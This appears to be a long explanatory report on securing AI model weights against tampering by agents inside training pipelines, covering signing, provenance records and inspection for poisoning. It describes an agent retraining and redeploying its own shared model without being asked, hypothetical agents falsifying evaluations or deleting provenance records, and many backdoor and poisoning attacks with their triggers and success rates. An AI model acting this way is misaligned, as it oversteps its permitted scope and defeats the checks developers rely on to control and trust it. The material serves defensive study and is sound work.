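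CoSAI advises verifying a model just before loading it from disk into memory. A check at download is also useful, but an agent could edit the file on the server's disk afterwards. A restarted training job should also verify its checkpoint, because an agent could edit it after a crash and the rest of the run would then build on the altered weights. Companies can automate these checks. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes a tool that validates signed models in Kubernetes, a system many companies use to start and manage programs on their servers.

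Supporters of signing assume that the training infrastructure is secure, which is doubtful when agents help with training. Google says that signatures let every user trust the model "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". If an agent changes the weights before the developer signs them, the signature will protect the altered version.

This has already happened with ordinary software. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, intruders added malicious code to a network-management product as the company's own systems built it. SolarWinds then signed the result, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The intruders didn't need the signing key, though CoSAI mentions the attack as an example of a leaked one.

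### Merkle trees

SHA-256 normally reads a file from beginning to end, and each step depends on the one before, so a single hash of a very large file can't use many processors at once. A Merkle tree gets around this. The program cuts the file into blocks and hashes each block separately. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, which is called the root. With four blocks, and H as the hash function:

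```
                 root = H(h12, h34)
                /                  \
      h12 = H(h1, h2)          h34 = H(h3, h4)
        /        \               /        \
      h1          h2           h3          h4
      |           |            |           |
   block 1     block 2      block 3     block 4
```

A change to any block changes the root hash, so the developer needs to sign only the root hash. Processors can hash different blocks at the same time.

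Merkle trees also save work when only part of a file changes. If the developer edits block 3, the program recomputes h3, h34 and the root, which is three hashes instead of seven. The saving grows with file size. Gan and Ghodsi use blocks of 8,192 bytes, so 2 TB of weights would make about 244 million blocks, with 28 levels of the tree above them. Updating one block would take 29 hashes, while rebuilding the whole tree would take almost 500 million.

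How much time hashing in blocks saves depends on the kind of training. Ordinary training changes nearly every weight between checkpoints, so almost all the blocks need new hashes and the only gain comes from working in parallel. Fine-tuning often leaves most layers frozen, so their hashes can be reused. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) considers a company with 10,000 model variants averaging 50 GB each. It estimates that verifying them one after another on ordinary processors would take 50 to 100 hours. When several variants share a part, the paper's design would verify that part only once.

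The shortcut for partial changes is safe for the developer, who knows which blocks changed. A server checking for tampering doesn't have that information, so it must hash every block it will use. To check one block against the signed root, the server needs only the 28 neighbouring hashes on the way up the tree, which total 896 bytes. A machine that loads a small part of a large model can therefore check that part without reading the rest.

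### What hashing costs

One processor core with built-in instructions for SHA-256 can hash roughly 2 GB per second. For a trillion-parameter model, the times would be:

| What is hashed | One stream | 100 streams |
|---|---|---|
| Release, 2 TB | 1,000 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Training checkpoint, 14 TB | 7,000 seconds | 70 seconds |

Hashing a training checkpoint in a single stream would take almost two hours, which is too slow for a job that saves every hour. A hundred streams would be fast enough, but only if the storage can deliver 200 GB per second. If the storage delivers 5 GB per second, hashing the 2 TB release takes at least 400 seconds, however many streams there are. The server has to read the files anyway to load the model, so hashing them as they arrive would add little to the loading time.

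Signing every checkpoint takes far fewer resources than keeping them all. Hashing 155 checkpoints a day means processing about 2,170 TB, or 25 GB per second. Thirteen hashing streams could do that, which is very little for a cluster with 16,000 GPUs. Locking all those checkpoints for 30 days would require 65 PB of storage. The signed manifests are tiny, so the company could keep them indefinitely. It could then sign all 155 checkpoints and lock only one an hour.

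Gan and Ghodsi moved the hashing to the GPU, where the weights have to go anyway. Their largest test model, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion weights and takes up 8.6 GB. Hashing it on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. Their fastest method builds a Merkle tree from the weights in GPU memory. On a workstation GPU, it was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the processor.

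The 269-fold speed-up is for SHA-3, a newer function that ordinary processors compute slowly. With SHA-256, the speed-up was at most 30-fold on the same GPU and 52-fold on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The comparison was also with a single processor stream. A hundred streams could in principle beat one GPU, although a cluster could also spread GPU hashing over many chips. Gan and Ghodsi didn't test models close to a trillion parameters.

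Their fastest method needed 54 MB of extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL. A simpler one, which first copies all the weights into one continuous block, doubled the memory and would not work on a GPU that the model nearly fills. A third version was usually slower but produced a separate hash for each layer. A developer who has asked an agent to fine-tune only the last few layers could use these hashes to check whether the other layers stayed the same.

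Hashing on the GPU also improves security because it checks the copy of the weights that the model will run from. An agent therefore can't edit the file unnoticed between a disk check and loading. It could still change the weights in memory after the GPU check.

### A test on a model with a backdoor

*BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested a signed manifest against a real attack on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open 176-billion-weight model released in August 2026. The model's built-in memory consists of a large table of learned values and a few small groups of weights, called tensors, that control how those values enter the model's calculations. The researchers retrained six of these tensors, or 0.019% of the model, and left everything else unchanged.

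This was enough to plant a backdoor. When a prompt contained the trigger "ZQV-7192", the altered model complied with 47.8% of the harmful requests from one benchmark. A second version, trained for another benchmark, complied with 64.0%. Without the trigger, the rates were 0.9% and zero. Someone who tested the model without knowing the trigger would probably have missed the backdoor.

The researchers also wrote a program that checks the model's files against a signed manifest before the model loads. It accepted the original model, rejected the altered one, and identified exactly the six tensors that had changed.

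The rejection was expected, but the test is evidence that the procedure works on a full-size model and can identify the altered part. It also shows the danger of partial checks. The attack left the main body of the model and the memory table untouched, so a developer who verified only those would have missed it.

Fogel and colleagues list what their program cannot catch:

- a model that was already malicious when the developer signed it
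- a compromise of the signing system or of the pipeline that builds the model
- a change to the weights after the check, while the model is running.

An agent that works inside the developer's training and serving systems may be able to do all of these things, none of which is easy for an outsider who tampers with a download.

### What the signature has to cover

A model's behaviour depends on more than its weights. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, planted a backdoor in a model without retraining it or changing its existing weights. They edited the computation graph, the list of operations the model performs on its inputs. Some file formats, such as ONNX, store this graph with the weights.

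The HiddenLayer researchers first compared the model's internal activity on harmless and harmful prompts to find a direction linked to refusing. They then added operations to the graph that check for a trigger word and, when it appears, shift the model's activity away from refusal. With the trigger, Microsoft's Phi-3 complied with 62% of harmful requests and Meta's Llama 3.2 with 70%. Both had previously refused all of them. Responses took only 1.2% longer.

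Hashing every file in the model would reveal this attack, because the graph it changes is stored in those files. Schulz and colleagues write that traditional checksums are ineffective against the attack, which is true of a checksum that covers only the weights. They recommend signing the whole graph, and an OMS manifest does this if the graph is in the signed folder.

Other small files need the same protection. The tokenizer turns text into the numbers the model works with, so an agent that swapped the entries for "allow" and "deny" could reverse the meaning of an instruction. The configuration file sets properties such as the number of layers. Many models also come with a chat template, which arranges the conversation before the tokenizer processes it. Fogel and colleagues have written about backdoors that consist of hidden instructions in such a template. These files are often only a few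 kilobytes to a few megabytes, and an agent can edit them without any knowledge of machine learning. For a training checkpoint, the manifest should also list the optimizer state.

Even a complete manifest covers only the files in the folder. For many models, the computation graph is in the serving program's code, and companies usually store the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) separately from both. An agent could alter either one without changing a signed file. The company therefore also needs to sign the serving program, with ordinary software-signing tools, and control who can edit the prompt.

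## The case for recording where every set of weights came from

A signature on a released model covers whatever weights reached the signing step, even if an agent had already inserted its own fine-tune. The signature doesn't show which checkpoint the release came from, what data went into it or who started the training job.

Supporters of provenance records want a signed statement of the inputs and outputs of every step in producing a model's weights. Google (2023) compared training a model to building a program from source code, with the training data as a dependency, meaning an outside component the build needs. Software companies already record their builds this way, so much of the tooling exists.

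The records would also help a company clean up after an incident, which is one of CoSAI's reasons for wanting them. If a company discovers that an agent altered a base model months earlier, it can use complete records to list every later model that descends from the altered one. Banerjee and Aarne would extend the records to synthetic training data, noting which model generated each sample. They are concerned about subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to that trait. This happens only if both models come from the same base model, which is common inside one company. The list of affected models should therefore include any that were trained on the altered model's output.

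### What a provenance record contains

in-toto is an open framework for signed statements about software. Each statement identifies a file by its hash and makes a claim about it in a fixed format. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines the format for claims about how a file came to exist. A record for a fine-tune could look like this, with invented values and hashes cut to four characters:

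```
subject                model a40b
buildType              fine-tuning
externalParameters     learning rate 0.00001, 2 passes, seed 1234
resolvedDependencies   parent model 7c1e, dataset 90d2, code 4be1
builder                company training service
metadata               job 8841, started 09:00, finished 17:40
company_startedBy      engineer-31
company_approvedBy     engineer-07
```

| Item | Use |
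|---|---|
| Hash of the result | Ties the record to one exact set of files |
| Hash of the parent | Leads to the parent's own record |
| Hashes of the data and code | Show whether the job used the approved versions |
| Settings and random seed | Help someone repeat the training |
| Training service | Shows which system ran the job and wrote the record |
| Who started and approved the job | Lets a release check reject jobs that broke the company's rules |

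The training service writes the record, so the person or agent who starts a job can't simply make up its contents. The external parameters still come from whoever requested the job, so SLSA treats them as untrusted and requires someone to check them before using the result. It also tells verifiers to accept only specific pairs of signer and service, so they reject a record that claims to come from the production training service but was signed with an experimental cluster's key.

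The last two lines of the example are extensions, because SLSA has no standard field for who started or approved a job. Programs ignore extensions they don't recognise, so an approval recorded there protects the model only if the company's own release check requires it.

Other SLSA rules fit software builds better than training runs. At Build Level 3, the external parameters must be complete, meaning that outsiders have no other way to influence the build. That is realistic for a ten-minute software build, but a large training run can last months, and engineers and agents may restart it or change its settings. To keep the records accurate, the developer could close the current record at each intervention and open a new one, with the latest checkpoint as its parent.

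The rules for the list of dependencies are looser still. Even at Level 3, SLSA requires only a "best effort" at completeness. An agent that can edit the training script could make it download a dataset that is missing from the record. The training service could prevent this by blocking every download that isn't on the list.

### A chain of four records

Suppose a company trains a base model, fine-tunes it for coding, gives it safety training and compresses it for release. Each step produces new files and a new record:

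| Step | Hash of the result | Hash of the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Base training | `7c1e` | None |
| Fine-tuning for coding | `a40b` | `7c1e` |
| Safety training | `e93d` | `a40b` |
| Compression | `52f8` | `e93d` |

Before loading the release, a server computes its hash, `52f8`, and finds the record that lists `52f8` as the result. The record gives `e93d` as the parent, so the server looks up the record for `e93d` and continues until it reaches the base model. It also checks the signature on each record.

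Suppose an agent copies the safety-trained model and fine-tunes it on a machine outside the training service. The new file has the hash `d06a`. The agent submits it to the compression service, which produces a file with the hash `91b7`, signs it and writes a truthful record giving `d06a` as the parent. A server that checks only the signature would load this file, but one that follows the chain would refuse because it would find no record of how `d06a` was created.

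The agent can't write the missing record without the training service's signing key. It also can't make the compression service record `e93d` as the parent if the service hashes its input instead of relying on a name or hash that the agent supplies.

It could instead delete records, which would work if the server doesn't require them. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean, a contributor to the model-signing project, argues that a model's signature should not cover its other records. Companies add records throughout a model's life, such as the results of security scans, and a signature that covered the file of records would fail whenever someone added one. But a signature that doesn't cover the records remains valid after someone deletes a provenance record, so users who care about that record need a policy that rejects models without it.

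### When the agent's fine-tune has a valid record

The harder case is an agent that uses the official training service. The agent starts a job from `e93d`, the job runs normally, and the service signs a record with `d06a` as the result and `agent-12` as the identity that started the job. After compression the chain has five records, all with valid signatures. Every parent has a record, so a check of hashes and signatures will accept the model.

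This could happen without deception. If a training service had recorded the unrequested fine-tune in Irregular's experiment, the record would probably have been accurate.

Only a policy on who may do what would stop this model. The company could, for example, require that:

- safety training is the last training step before compression
- a person approves any model that an agent trained before it goes into production
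- whoever started a job can't also approve it.

The first rule would reject the agent's model even if someone had approved it by mistake. It would also reject legitimate fixes made after safety training, so the company would have to repeat that training after each one. Repeating it is expensive but has some value anyway, because fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when nobody intends it to.

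The second rule works only if agents have their own accounts. An agent that works under an engineer's account would appear in the record as that engineer. Companies could let agents train experimental models but control which models can leave the experimental area. This seems more practical than banning agents from starting training jobs. A ban would avoid the problem, but companies increasingly use agents for this work.

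### Adoption for AI models

Engineers have shown that SLSA and in-toto can work for AI, but there is little sign that companies routinely use them for training runs. *Atlas* (2025) describes a prototype that combines records from the whole training pipeline with trusted hardware and public logs, and tries it on two example pipelines. In May 2026, OpenSSF (2026) listed model provenance "throughout the entire model lifecycle" among the aims of its AI security group. Version 1.2 of SLSA mainly added rules for protecting source code.

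Sun and Evans (2026), two Dell researchers, said in an October conference talk that AI models "remain outside" SLSA, in-toto and similar frameworks. They identified fragmented lineage, training environments that nobody can verify, unsigned models and pipeline histories that someone could alter unnoticed. They also presented a working pipeline built from existing tools that detects steps in the wrong order, the kind of check that would catch a fine-tune after safety training.

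Governments have shown more interest in bills of materials, which list a product's components. CISA said in 2023 that these lists should cover AI models, and the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published guidelines in 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency Supply and Demand Based Paths Toward AIBOMs* (2026). A bill of materials can name a model's parent and datasets but gives less detail about how a particular job combined them, so it would complement a provenance record without replacing it.

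*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signed records for a model's training data, weights, any compression and deployment. Each record contains the hash of the one before it. The server would also sign every answer, so a customer could trace it back to a particular set of weights and its training data.

The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif, who works at CyberSecAI, a London company, intended it to become a standard, but a draft has no official standing. It expired on 2 October 2026, and Sharif doesn't appear to have posted a newer version.

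The draft also has gaps. Its sample record for weights has a field for the training data but none for a parent model, so it would need an addition to represent the fine-tune in the example above. Its compression record is more detailed and lists how far each layer's compressed weights differ from the originals. Sharif wants to catch models that behave well at full precision but misbehave once compressed, an attack that succeeded 88.7% of the time in research the draft cites. Unusually large differences could reveal a change made during compression. But if an attacker prepared the original weights so that ordinary rounding triggers the bad behaviour, the differences would look normal.

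### How much of a training run to record

A record for each finished model still leaves long gaps, because base training alone can take months. Banerjee and Aarne consider recording some or all of the following at every training step:

- the weights before and after the update
- the gradients, which show how changing each weight would affect the error
- the optimizer state
- the settings, random seed and measured error
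- the batch of training data.

They call for research on a version that scales, because storage would be a bottleneck. Full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model would take up 121 PB a day, and gradients, at two bytes per weight, would add about 17 PB.

The weights, gradients and optimizer state take up almost all of this space. If the record identifies each batch by its position in a stored dataset, the other items would take less than 90 MB a day, assuming 10 KB per step. A developer could therefore keep these smaller items for every step and save full checkpoints only once an hour. An auditor who doubted the record for a particular hour could try to repeat that hour's training from the previous checkpoint, although Banerjee and Aarne note that training doesn't normally give exactly the same result twice.

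They also propose signed records of each checkpoint's data sources, settings and evaluation results, which would help reveal unauthorised changes between one checkpoint and the next. For deployment, they want logs of who approved the model, what tests it went through and how it should behave. Investigators could then compare the model's actual behaviour with its intended behaviour.

### Mislabelled checkpoints in Pythia

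One case shows how a simple rule about hashes can expose a false history. EleutherAI published checkpoints from throughout the training of Pythia, its family of open models, so researchers use them to study how models develop. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six Pythia models and required the checkpoints from different steps of each run to have different hashes. Training changes the weights, so two steps should never produce identical files.

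The 2.8-billion-weight model failed because its checkpoints had different step numbers but identical contents. The files had plausible sizes and loaded normally, so ordinary checks would have missed the problem. Anyone who used them to study changes during training would have been comparing copies of the same weights.

William Li's *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* (2026) traces five generations of uploads of Pythia 2.8b. EleutherAI trained two variants of the model, one on the Pile, its standard text collection, and the other on a "deduped" copy without repeated documents. The standard variant was corrupt in the last three generations. In the newest, the single-file versions did not change from one training step to the next. In the version split into shards, each checkpoint was instead a copy of the deduped model from the same step.

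Xun's rule would catch the first fault but not the second, because the copied shards change from step to step. To find the second, someone has to compare hashes across both variants or have a record of which run produced each file. If EleutherAI had signed the files as uploaded, signatures alone would have caught neither fault.

Li also investigated whether the deduped model had trained on the wrong data. He restarted training from its first checkpoint, once with each version of the Pile, and measured how far the results were from the published weights. In the closest reproduction, the distance was 2.36 with the standard Pile and 2.63 with the deduped one. For a smaller Pythia model, which Li had no reason to doubt, the distance was smaller with the deduped Pile. He called the evidence "convincing but not conclusive". A provenance record with the hash of the dataset would probably have settled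 the question in minutes.

There is no evidence that anyone tampered with Pythia, and EleutherAI was fixing the files when Li wrote. But Pythia's checkpoints are among the most closely studied in the field, and several faulty ones were still uploaded with plausible labels. If an agent deliberately relabelled a checkpoint at a company that kept no records, the change could go unnoticed in the same way.

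### Testing descent without records

Weights contain evidence of their own history, which investigators can use when records are missing. Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them survive later fine-tuning. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes tests of whether two models started from separate random numbers. The tests correctly identified every related pair among the 210 pairs of 21 open models. A second version, designed to withstand attempts to hide the relationship, can also show which parts of one model came from another.

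To test whether two models are related, Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiply together the weight matrices within each block of a model, remove a pattern that all trained models of this type share, and compare what remains. Related models score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0. On two sets of small models, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair, even after fine-tuning, pruning (setting some weights to zero) or compression. Rearranging a model's neurons without changing its behaviour didn't affect the score. The method also correctly identified which three of ten public models were related to LLaMA-2.

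These tests could expose a model that an agent had trained from scratch elsewhere and swapped in. They would be little help against an agent that fine-tuned the company's own model or deployed a checkpoint from before safety training, because both are related to the approved model.

Other tests examine only a model's answers, which suits customers who can't see the weights. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to find all of a model's ancestors at a chosen level of confidence, including when it combines several models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) looks for traces of the order in which the original model saw its training data. It requires access to that data and takes a fair amount of resources to run. *Stemma* (2026) assumes nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade the test, which is a risky assumption when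 a capable agent is involved.

Knowing that two models are related doesn't show which came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a third model from the same family, the "witness". Suppose a parent has two children, A and B, and B is the witness. Subtracting one model's weights from another's gives a direction of change. The directions from the parent to A and to B usually have little in common, since each child learned something different. The directions from A to the parent and to B are more alike, because both begin by undoing A's training.

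The test measures this similarity as a cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Let ρ be the cosine between the two children's updates, and λ the size of A's update divided by the size of B's:

```
score from the parent  =  ρ
score from child A     =  (λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)
```

If the updates are equally large and at right angles, the parent scores 0 and the child about 0.71. The test labels the model with the lower score as the parent. On 176 language models from 16 families, it was right in 95.3% of decisions. It also ordered the models correctly in all five fine-tuning chains tested. The answers used to check it came from descriptions on Hugging Face, which may contain mistakes.

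The formula also shows that the test can fail, because the child scores higher than the parent only when ρ is less than half of λ. If A's update is a tenth the size of B's and ρ is 0.1, the child scores 0 and the parent 0.1, so the test gets the order backwards. A small, targeted fine-tune by an agent could produce this situation, especially if the only available witness had been trained much more heavily.

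## The case that an unaltered file can still hold the wrong model

Hashes, signatures and provenance records can show that a file is the one the developer approved, but not that the developer was right to approve it. An agent that writes training data, edits the code that scores a model's answers or runs its evaluations can change a successor model before anyone hashes its file. The developer then signs the altered model, and every later integrity check passes. Banerjee and Aarne warn that poisoned training data may leave no obvious signs in the finished model.

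This worry is older than language models. Compilers turn source code into software a machine can run, and in 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described one rigged to add a backdoor to the login program. It also rigged any new compiler built with it. People could inspect the source code of both the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong.

A file with a valid provenance record can still have the wrong contents. In June 2026 attackers used a self-spreading program called Miasma to hijack the publishing credentials for a set of Red Hat packages. They then released malicious versions of 32 packages with SLSA signatures, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*.

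### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means adding examples to the training data that teach the model something its developer doesn't want. Banerjee and Aarne cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The number needed barely grew with the amount of training data, so a bigger dataset gives little protection. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a real case from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and users could then get around the model's safeguards.

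In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), 0.1% of which came from poisoned documents. These documents looked like ordinary technical notes but stated as fact that a certain kind of file path calls for a certain command. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands.

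For 92.7% of requests containing such a path, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. Without that trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on standard benchmarks.

This took about 500,000 documents (the 0.1%), far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 in a weaker version of the attack, its success rate fell from 20% to 1.4%. The figure of 250 therefore applies to simple behaviours and isn't a general threshold. But an agent whose job is to generate training data may have little trouble producing 500,000 short documents, and a filter that caught 99% of them would still let 5,000 through.

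Hu and colleagues also assumed the attacker was an outsider who could only post text on the web and knew nothing about how the developer trained its models. An agent inside the company might be able to see which documents pass the filters, or add its own documents after filtering.

Later stages of training are vulnerable too. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of coding agents, warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both let an attacker run code on the user's machine. A team that starts from a poisoned checkpoint can sign every later step correctly and still release a compromised model.

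### Reward code and evaluations

In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent that edits the scoring program can change what the model learns. Developers also use evaluation results to decide which checkpoint to keep, so an agent that falsifies those results could get a worse checkpoint approved without changing any weights.

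The change can look harmless. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) gave poisoned practice tasks to coding agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools. The tasks involved fetching pages from test servers with untrusted security certificates, so only code that skipped the certificate check could pass. The scoring did not explicitly reward unsafe code. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote itself instructions that often made it skip the check on ordinary tasks too. Such habits often survived further practice on clean tasks.

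The attack was not reliable. It worked on one of the three systems only after the researchers rewrote one of that system's internal prompts, and several other vulnerabilities they tried were less promising. The experiment also didn't change the underlying models' weights, so it doesn't show that the habit of writing unsafe code would enter them. But reinforcement learning on the same tasks would reward the same unsafe code, and it does change the weights.

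### Traits that pass through generated data

Training data can also carry a trait that no reader would find in it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a "teacher" model with a trait, such as a preference for owls, generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers picked up the trait. This is the subliminal learning that Banerjee and Aarne worry about.

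*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A trait corresponds to a direction in the teacher's internal activity, and a shift in that direction also slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates. Training pushes the student to match those numbers. If the student has the same internals as the teacher, shifting in the same direction helps it match them, and it acquires the trait as a side effect. The same shift helps less in a model with different internals.

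Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely required both models to share a base model, but later work found a smaller effect across model families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes two students, one Qwen and one Llama, trained on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model told to love cats. After training, the Qwen student named the cat 57% to 80% of the time, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so only a few percent of the time, but it had never done so in 1,000 answers before training.

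In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the method into an attack that worked regardless of which model wrote the data and which learned from it. The attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. A company tracing the effects of an altered model therefore can't safely ignore models from other families.

The traits in the original study were simple, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Nature Asia. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex ones. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In another experiment, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated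 at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training.

These students never matched their teachers, and the results depended heavily on the setup. All of them were trained with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that LoRA is responsible for the effect. If so, large training runs that update every weight would be at less risk.

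### Testing the behaviour of each checkpoint

Draganov and colleagues want developers to audit the trained model as well, because filters can miss poisoned data. One way is to run behavioural tests on every checkpoint the developer keeps. Banerjee and Aarne expect such tests to catch both sabotage that makes a model less capable and systematic political bias, because these show up in ordinary use.

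Backdoors are much harder to catch. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how one person fine-tuned five open models to insert a potentially malicious change whenever they edited the Linux kernel. The models did so every time but behaved normally on all other tasks tested. If a model gives no bad answers to 3,000 test prompts without the trigger, the developer can be 95% confident that it would give bad answers to less than 0.1% of similar prompts, but learns nothing about prompts that contain the trigger.

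If investigators learn the trigger, old checkpoints can help them find when the backdoor appeared. With 98 checkpoints, they could test the middle one, discard half the range and repeat, which takes at most seven tests. But a backdoor may not show up in tests until after the training stage that planted it. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor rarely fired after pretraining, even with the trigger, because the model hadn't yet learned the format of an agent's conversations. It emerged during the first round of fine-tuning, so investigators relying only on these tests would have blamed that round's dataset, which was clean.

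Other tools search for unknown triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduces a scanner that gets a model to leak some of its training data, looks for recurring fragments, and uses them to reconstruct possible triggers. The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that had learned to give a fixed response to a trigger and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*.

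The result is promising, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 20%. A fixed response is also easy for the scanner to detect. A backdoor that responds to any female name has no single phrase for the scanner to recover.

### Comparing a model with its parent

A developer can also subtract the parent's weights from the child's and examine the difference. Its size shows how far the weights moved, and its location shows which layers changed. Its rank shows how many independent patterns the change contains. Suppose the difference in one small table of weights, in thousandths, is:

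```
2  4  6
1  2  3
3  6  9
```

Every row is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), so the rank is 1. If the 9 were a 10, its row would no longer be a multiple of (1, 2, 3), and the rank would be 2.

Rank is useful because LoRA limits it. A LoRA job with rank 16 can change each table by at most 16 patterns. If the provenance record lists only that job but the difference in a table contains 17 patterns, something else has changed the weights. Rounding adds many tiny patterns, so the developer has to count only those clearly larger than the rounding error.

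| Measure | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The weights moved much further than in similar jobs | A small change with a large effect |
| Location | Layers changed that the job should have left alone | Poisoned training confined to the permitted layers |
| Rank | More patterns than the LoRA setting allows | Poisoned training within the limit, or any full fine-tune |

Comparing a weight file with the original works best for catching direct edits to the weights. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* notes that even the smallest edit shows up in this comparison, and Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier agents can identify suspicious edits.

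Comparing a model's weights with its parent's works poorly against poisoned data, because a normal training job produces the altered weights. The AISLE experiment used a single LoRA addition for each model, so the differences would have had the size and rank of a legitimate job. A model poisoned during pretraining has no clean parent, since training starts from random numbers.

### Separate approval of changes

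The remaining proposal extends the rule that whoever starts a training job can't also approve it. A second person would have to approve every new dataset, scoring program or set of weights before a training job or server could use it.

Approval doesn't show that the reviewer understood the change. Nobody can read 500,000 documents carefully, and a million lists of numbers contain nothing a reader would object to. Review is more useful for scoring programs, which are usually short enough to read. For example, a reviewer who tried the certificate tasks might ask why only unsafe code could pass.

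### Tying a test result to a model

Supporters of signing can accept all this and still reply that an inspection counts only if the model inspected is the model deployed. Otherwise an agent could submit a harmless model for testing and deploy another. A hash ties the two together. The evaluation service could sign a statement like this one, with invented values:

```
subject    model 52f8
claim      evaluation
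tests      safety suite 3b7a
result     refused 996 of 1,000 harmful requests
signer     company evaluation service
```

Before loading a model, the server would compute its hash and require a passing test result for that exact hash. In the earlier chain of four records, `52f8` was the compressed release and `e93d` was the safety-trained model before compression. A test of `e93d` should not count for `52f8`, because some models misbehave only after compression.

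Like the compression service, the evaluation service has to hash the files it loads rather than rely on a hash from an agent. It also has to be outside the agent's control, because a signature on a falsified result would still be valid.

Comparing a child model with its parent also depends on hashes. If an agent has added the child's backdoor to the stored copy of the parent, subtracting one set of weights from the other will cancel out the backdoor. The developer needs a reference hash to check that the stored parent is the original.

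### Where to put effort first

Few people on either side would choose only signing or only inspection. Banerjee and Aarne recommend secure infrastructure, data audits, model audits, and AI control, which means monitoring a deployed model on the assumption that it may be compromised. They consider all four "significantly underdeveloped". The two sides disagree mainly about which defenses to fund and build first.

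The arguments for starting with signing are that it takes few resources, the tools exist, and inspection results can't be trusted without it. Sceptics can answer that a company may sign everything, consider its models protected, and still let its agents write training data and scoring code.

Hashing takes little effort, so it makes sense to do it first, but that doesn't justify delaying other protections. Where agents already write training data or scoring programs, controlling what they can add deserves more of the remaining effort than further protection for finished files. Hu and colleagues give higher priority to checking an agent's commands before they run, because they doubt that developers can guarantee clean data. Those checks would stop some harmful actions even if the backdoor went undetected, but the altered weights would remain, and the model could still pass on its behaviour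 through any training data it wrote.

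## Do agents change weights unasked, and how small a change matters?

In a controlled experiment, agents changed a model's weights without being told to. In other experiments, agents transformed the behaviour of a small language model by editing fewer than one in 6,000 of its weights. All these experiments used open models, most of them far smaller than the ones leading companies serve, so how far the results apply to the largest models is partly guesswork.

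### An agent that retrained its own model

Irregular, an AI security company, built a system in which one copy of an open-weights model ran a coding agent and another copy ran an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded from the same checkpoint, as they might at a company that hosts a single capable model and uses it for everything.

The application turned plain-language requests into a query language called kelp. Irregular had made kelp up, so the model had never seen it, and the application started at 0% on the test queries. For example, a request to add a column containing each rating minus 1.09 should have produced:

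```
kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)
```

The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly, without mentioning training, weights or deployment. The agent had the application's code, tools for measuring accuracy, training programs, the model's weights and a way to put a new model into service. It could have changed only the code around the model, but it traced the wrong answers to the shared model, retrained it and put the new version into service. The application and all later copies of the agent then ran on the new weights.

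This didn't happen every time. Capable models often thought of fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code hinted at it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when the application offered a clear fix, such as a kelp manual that the agent could add to the application's prompt. This pattern looks more like an agent choosing the most promising repair than one that wants to change itself.

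That is only mildly reassuring for an AI developer. The agents that maintain its training clusters are capable models with access to weights and training tools, and these are the conditions that made fine-tuning more likely. The developer can't take the tools away because the agents need them for their work.

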